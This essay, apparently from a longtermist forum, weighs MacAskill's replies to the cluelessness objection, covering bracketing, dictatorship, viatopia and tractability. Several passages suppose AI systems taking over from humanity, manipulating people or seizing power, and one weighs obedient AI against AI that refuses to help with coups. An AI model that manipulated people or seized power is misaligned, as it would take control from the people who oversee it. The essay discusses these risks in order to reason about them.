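Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under the maximality rule, a single dissenting probability assignment is enough to prevent a judgment that one action is better than another. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. The rule doesn't settle whether to take it, however large the possible gain. Vinding proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. When the range for an action compared with doing nothing includes both losses and gains, one simple measure is the midpoint of the range divided by half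 its width, a score between −1 and 1. Helping the United States in the AI race scores 0.2, and the bonus of 0.0001 raises the score to 0.28, so weak evidence still affects the comparison.

The score still depends on where the range ends. If the highest reasonable value of r were 4 instead of 3, helping would score −0.14. DiGiovanni replied to Vinding that when he considers real choices, he can't tell whether the possible gain is larger or smaller than the possible loss. Clifton added that when we use midpoints to compare two actions, adding the same background consequences to both can reverse the result. Vinding's approach is most convincing when the range is so lopsided that its exact limits hardly matter. Its usefulness for lock-in therefore depends on whether any real attempt to influence lock-in has possible gains that clearly exceed its possible losses.

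"Impartial Partially" defended "bracketing", setting aside the effects we can't weigh and deciding on the basis of the rest. In the "bottom-up" version, we ask which option is better for each person and count only the cases in which we can tell. In the "top-down" version, we look for the largest group of people for whom we can judge the overall effect. Someone who brackets can donate bednets because they save children, without assuming that the distant effects cancel out. But the result depends on how we group the effects. In the AI race, we could count only the benefit of a liberal lock-in, or only the added risk of a takeover. Bracketing also tends to favour projects with near-term benefits. It offers little support for trying to influence lock-in, because the main reason to do so is the distant effects, which we set aside when we can't weigh them.

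## What has MacAskill said that answers the objection?

MacAskill's most direct known reply to the cluelessness objection is one sentence in a May 2026 forum comment responding to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He estimated a chance below 1% that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a chance above 50% that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He wrote that cluelessness lowers the second figure, because we can't predict whether some of these events will make things better or worse, "but not by enough".

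MacAskill didn't say how much cluelessness lowers the figure. On his numbers, the second probability would have to fall about fiftyfold to match the first, so his comparison holds if we can predict the direction of more than about 2% of what might happen. Someone moderately worried about cluelessness could accept that. But both probabilities measure how likely important events are, while DiGiovanni denies that we know how to influence such events for the better, and MacAskill's comment gives no argument against that claim.

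MacAskill doesn't seem to have developed the point elsewhere. In November 2025 he gave the Future of Life Institute a podcast interview, *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*. Its chapters cover moral error, lock-in and space governance, but none is about cluelessness. In October 2026, his forum profile showed no comments newer than those under Hutchinson's post, so he probably didn't join the forum's August 2026 debate about DiGiovanni's argument.

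Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, answered readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026. He was "certainly not confident" that the effects of our actions could last for millions of years, but thought it plausible enough to influence our priorities where we can explain how a decision might have systematic long-run effects. He added that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses between Forethought's topics, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is a good reason to work on them, and DiGiovanni could agree, since he accepts that we have reasons to act besides total consequences. But it doesn't show that the work improves the distant future, so a fuller answer has to come from arguments MacAskill made for other purposes.

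### If we can rank humans above AI, why not one country above another?

MacAskill rejects the exception that many longtermists make for extinction and AI takeover, because he thinks these cases require the same kind of judgement as other attempts to improve the far future. An AI that disempowered humanity would almost certainly still settle space, so the future would be long either way, and preventing a takeover affects who controls it. He also puts the chance that humans would survive a takeover at perhaps 80% or more, because all of present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

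Anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that a civilisation run by humans would be better than one run by AI. If we can make that judgement about two futures lasting millions of years, MacAskill sees no reason why we couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

MacAskill extends the argument to extinction. If a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. Let the value of our future be 1, the chance of a replacement civilisation be p, and the value of its future be r. Extinction then changes the expected value from 1 to p × r. If p were 80% and the replacement's future were as valuable as ours, extinction would reduce expected value by 20%. With the same p, extinction would increase expected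 value if r were above 1.25. These figures are invented, but they show that even the case for preventing extinction depends on how a replacement civilisation would compare with ours.

The argument seems to have some force with people who make an exception for extinction. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that almost nothing we do has predictable effects over the very long run, but she conceded that she may have been too quick to treat extinction as permanent and political change as temporary. A commenter, Ben Millwood, pointed out that if spreading through space protects humanity from extinction, it may also protect our ideas and social structures. Both points are about whether effects persist, so they don't address the objection, which is about whether those effects are good or bad.

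The two comparisons differ somewhat in how hard it is to judge the sign of an effect. AI systems might fill space with something worthless, whereas American and Chinese rule might both change a great deal and end up resembling each other. Side effects can more easily outweigh a small difference between outcomes. But we know far more about existing governments than about the values of AI systems that nobody has built. A critic who accepts one ranking and rejects the other has to rely on differences like these, not just on the unpredictability of the far future.

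DiGiovanni avoids the problem by rejecting both rankings as guides to action. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, he said it was easy to deny that we should prefer trying to prevent AI misalignment to studying a branch of academic philosophy with no relevance to altruism. In the same discussion, Ben West asked whether someone who thinks a donation to an animal charity is better than torture should also think that aligned AI is better than misaligned AI. MacAskill's argument can lead someone from a view about AI takeover to a view about politics, but it doesn't answer West's question for someone who has no view about takeover.

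### Is a global dictatorship clearly worse?

Some rankings look easier than others, and MacAskill's best example is global dictatorship. He points to dictators' reluctance to rethink their values, and he expects dark personality traits, such as a lack of concern for others, to be more common in people who seize absolute power. A world with one ruler also has no moral trade, in which groups with different values each give up what matters less to them to get what matters more.

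Others share his concern. At a meeting on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine problems, and AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, ahead of misaligned AI. Only 16 people replied, and he warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

But elsewhere in the series there is an argument that a single decision-maker might do better. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as how society treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space, and that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factors are independent, the expected value is

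(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

If the five factors are fully correlated, because one person with good or bad judgement decides all of them, each has the same value x, and the expected value is the average of x⁵, which is 1/6. That is more than five times the expected value when the factors are independent. The correlated future also has a 13% chance of achieving at least half of the maximum value, compared with less than 0.1% for the independent one. It is better for successes to occur together because the factors multiply, so one serious mistake makes the total low even if everything else goes well.

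If a dictator's score on every factor were 28% lower, the expected value would fall to 1/32 and the dictator's advantage would disappear. Nobody has measured how much worse dictators are in the relevant ways, but MacAskill's reasons make a reduction of that size believable. A free society's decisions also don't have to be independent, since shared institutions and public debate could improve several factors at once.

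More importantly, the calculation leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Suppose a dictator might create a future as bad as the best one is good, and shared power carries no such risk. A 12% chance of that future would cancel the dictator's advantage. In a footnote to the series, MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bads deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods. With those weights, a 1% to 3% chance would be enough. It is therefore reasonable to think that global dictatorship would be worse than shared power, although this judgement depends heavily on how likely a cruel dictator is.

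Even if the ranking is right, side effects remain a problem. MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* proposes, among other things, speeding up AI development in democracies and promoting the semiconductor industries of America's allies. He admits that many of his proposals for preventing autocracy could encourage an international arms race.

His other proposals seem less likely to have that effect. Governments could buy military AI from several companies, or require AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Some side effects could also be favourable. Preventing a dictatorship might make an AI takeover less likely because, as another of Hutchinson's commenters observed, a dictator might hand more control to AI systems to stay in power.

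However, an AI system that refuses to help with a coup is not completely obedient, and complete obedience might be safer. An AI system with no goals of its own has no reason to seize power, and if it starts manipulating people, its developers know that something has gone wrong. In an interview recorded in February 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill called this "a great argument" but wasn't sure whether it worked.

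He also gave reasons to doubt it. AI systems learn from the writing of people with goals, so they may acquire goals anyway, and it would be better to choose benign ones for them. Training a system to obey every order might also teach it to imitate the sort of person who would do so.

These are real reasons on both sides, as in Greaves's complex cluelessness, but here more evidence can help. Researchers can train models in both ways and compare how they behave. MacAskill considers the question empirical, which is a fair reply where experiments are possible. Researchers could learn from them which kind of AI system is more likely to seize power, but not which of the resulting civilisations would be better in a million years.

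### Keeping options open

MacAskill's most general answer is that we don't need to choose between final outcomes. He thinks we should assume that we have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures are like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He wants to aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future. In such a society, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful reflection.

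Some of his practical proposals follow from this aim. New laws and institutions could expire unless renewed, as Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to do after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. MacAskill suggests similar arrangements for AI rights and the ownership of space, where he thinks nobody yet knows enough to decide well. Governments could also delay space settlement or try to slow an intelligence explosion.

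This is a better response to unawareness than trying to predict everything in advance, because later generations could act on considerations that we have missed. But it works only if they use their freedom well. If we can't tell whether they will do more good than harm, we can't tell whether giving them more options is good. MacAskill's estimates imply that a surviving civilisation would be better than none, so he can assume more easily than DiGiovanni that later generations will do more good than harm.

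We also need to know that a given measure would keep options open. One of MacAskill's ideas for slowing an intelligence explosion is to help a country or coalition build a large lead, so that it can slow down at the crucial moment. He warns that this could produce a single, extremely powerful entity and so make autocracy more likely. His preferred versions spread power within the leading country or among several democracies, which reduces the danger but requires those in the lead to keep sharing power when they no longer have to.

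People who want the same delay can disagree about when it should happen. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued for pausing AI development immediately, before we lose opportunities to prepare. The reply was that a pause in two years might be ten times as useful, because AI systems could help with the preparation by then.

DiGiovanni applies the same criticism to "capacity-building" (gaining knowledge, money or influence for later use), which can also affect lock-in. He argues that even an evening spent thinking about which projects are robust could backfire if it makes a bad project more prominent in your mind and you later attempt it.

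In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a participant, K. Kirdan, found this hard to believe. Learning sometimes goes wrong in every field, but it usually helps, and Kirdan saw no reason why altruism should be an exception. However, Kirdan acknowledged that new information can widen a set of imprecise credences instead of narrowing it.

Unlike most learners, altruists who care about the far future never find out whether what they learned improved their decisions. Kirdan is probably still right that an evening's reading is better than random action. But this doesn't help the case for viatopia much, because viatopia would require new treaties, new institutions and a different balance of power, which have far larger side effects than reading does.

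A recent comment by MacAskill shows how a new consideration can complicate the plan. He speculated that some conscious states might perpetuate themselves very strongly without being especially good, a thought he said was new to him. A future being exploring possible experiences might enter one of these states and never leave, and the future might then consist mainly of such states. If he is right, a society that leaves people free to explore could lose most of its value, and keeping options open in the long run might require closing some of them early.

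### Tractability

In the series, MacAskill comes closest to addressing the objection when he discusses whether work on Flourishing is tractable. In the supplement, he and the economist Philip Trammell concede that the consequences of such work are hard to predict and accept a 90% discount, which reduces Flourishing's advantage in MacAskill's main example from 36-fold to 3.6-fold.

Discounting an effect makes it smaller but doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Suppose a project has a probability q of improving Flourishing, and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount. As in the donation example, its expected effect is then 2q − 1 times that of a project that is certain to help. A 90% discount is equivalent to a q of 55%, so anyone who applies it already assumes that the project is more likely to help than to harm.

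The formula also shows why MacAskill might not be worried. When the stakes are this high, even a slight ability to tell good changes from bad ones is very valuable. If the same effort would solve the same fraction of either problem, and work on survival were certain to help, work on Flourishing would do at least as much good if q were 51.4% or higher. But if our evidence allows any q between 45% and 55%, higher stakes increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

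MacAskill and Trammell also cite the record of AI safety as grounds for optimism. That record is good evidence that people can find useful research on a problem that once seemed too vague to work on. It is weaker evidence about long-run effects, because critics still dispute whether early warnings about advanced AI reduced or increased the danger.

The history of work on s-risks, which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, is less encouraging. MacAskill explains in a footnote why he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks. One of his reasons is that s-risks are hard to reduce, which he says has led many people who work on them to consider themselves "clueless". He cites an announcement of a leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works.

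MacAskill therefore accepts that cluelessness can lower the priority of long-term work, at least in a field other than his own. He doesn't explain in the footnote why his own field would be less vulnerable. Research on Flourishing is much newer, and he often recommends further research as the next step. But people who studied s-risks closely became less confident that they could help, and more research on Flourishing might have the same result.

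### The joint paper with Greaves

MacAskill addressed unawareness more explicitly in his paper with Greaves on strong longtermism, the latest version of which appeared in 2025. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never have considered that bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner could matter much more. We may be missing something equally important.

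Greaves and MacAskill give two replies. First, they say that everyone uses simplified models. Using a more detailed model might change which action looks best, but so might any other new information. They are asking which action is rational given what we know now, so they don't think either possibility counts against acting on our present estimates. Second, they say we can group everything we haven't thought of into a single "catch-all" possibility and assign it a probability and a value. If we later describe part of it in more detail, our estimates may change, but our earlier decision was still rational.

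The difficulty is in choosing the value. Suppose an action gains 0.002 units in the possibilities we have considered, and we give the catch-all a probability of 20%. If v is the action's effect in the catch-all, its expected effect is

0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × v = 0.0016 + 0.2v.

The action is worthwhile only if v is greater than −0.008. Setting v at zero relies on the cancelling-out assumption that DiGiovanni disputes, and we can't estimate v from past decisions because we have no record of their effects over a million years. Greaves and MacAskill show where the unknown effects belong in the calculation but don't give a way to estimate them.

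They also suggest that people who doubt the value of preventing extinction could remain longtermists and try to prevent other kinds of lock-in. DiGiovanni's point about side effects applies here too. Almost any serious attempt to influence who holds power after AGI would also change the risk of extinction, and these people can't tell whether that change is good or bad.

The first reply is right that the medieval longtermist could have made a rational decision from the available evidence, whatever people discovered later. But MacAskill also needs people today to be able to improve the far future predictably, which requires their estimates to be right about the direction of their effects more often than chance. The medieval longtermist's estimates could have been rational without meeting that standard.
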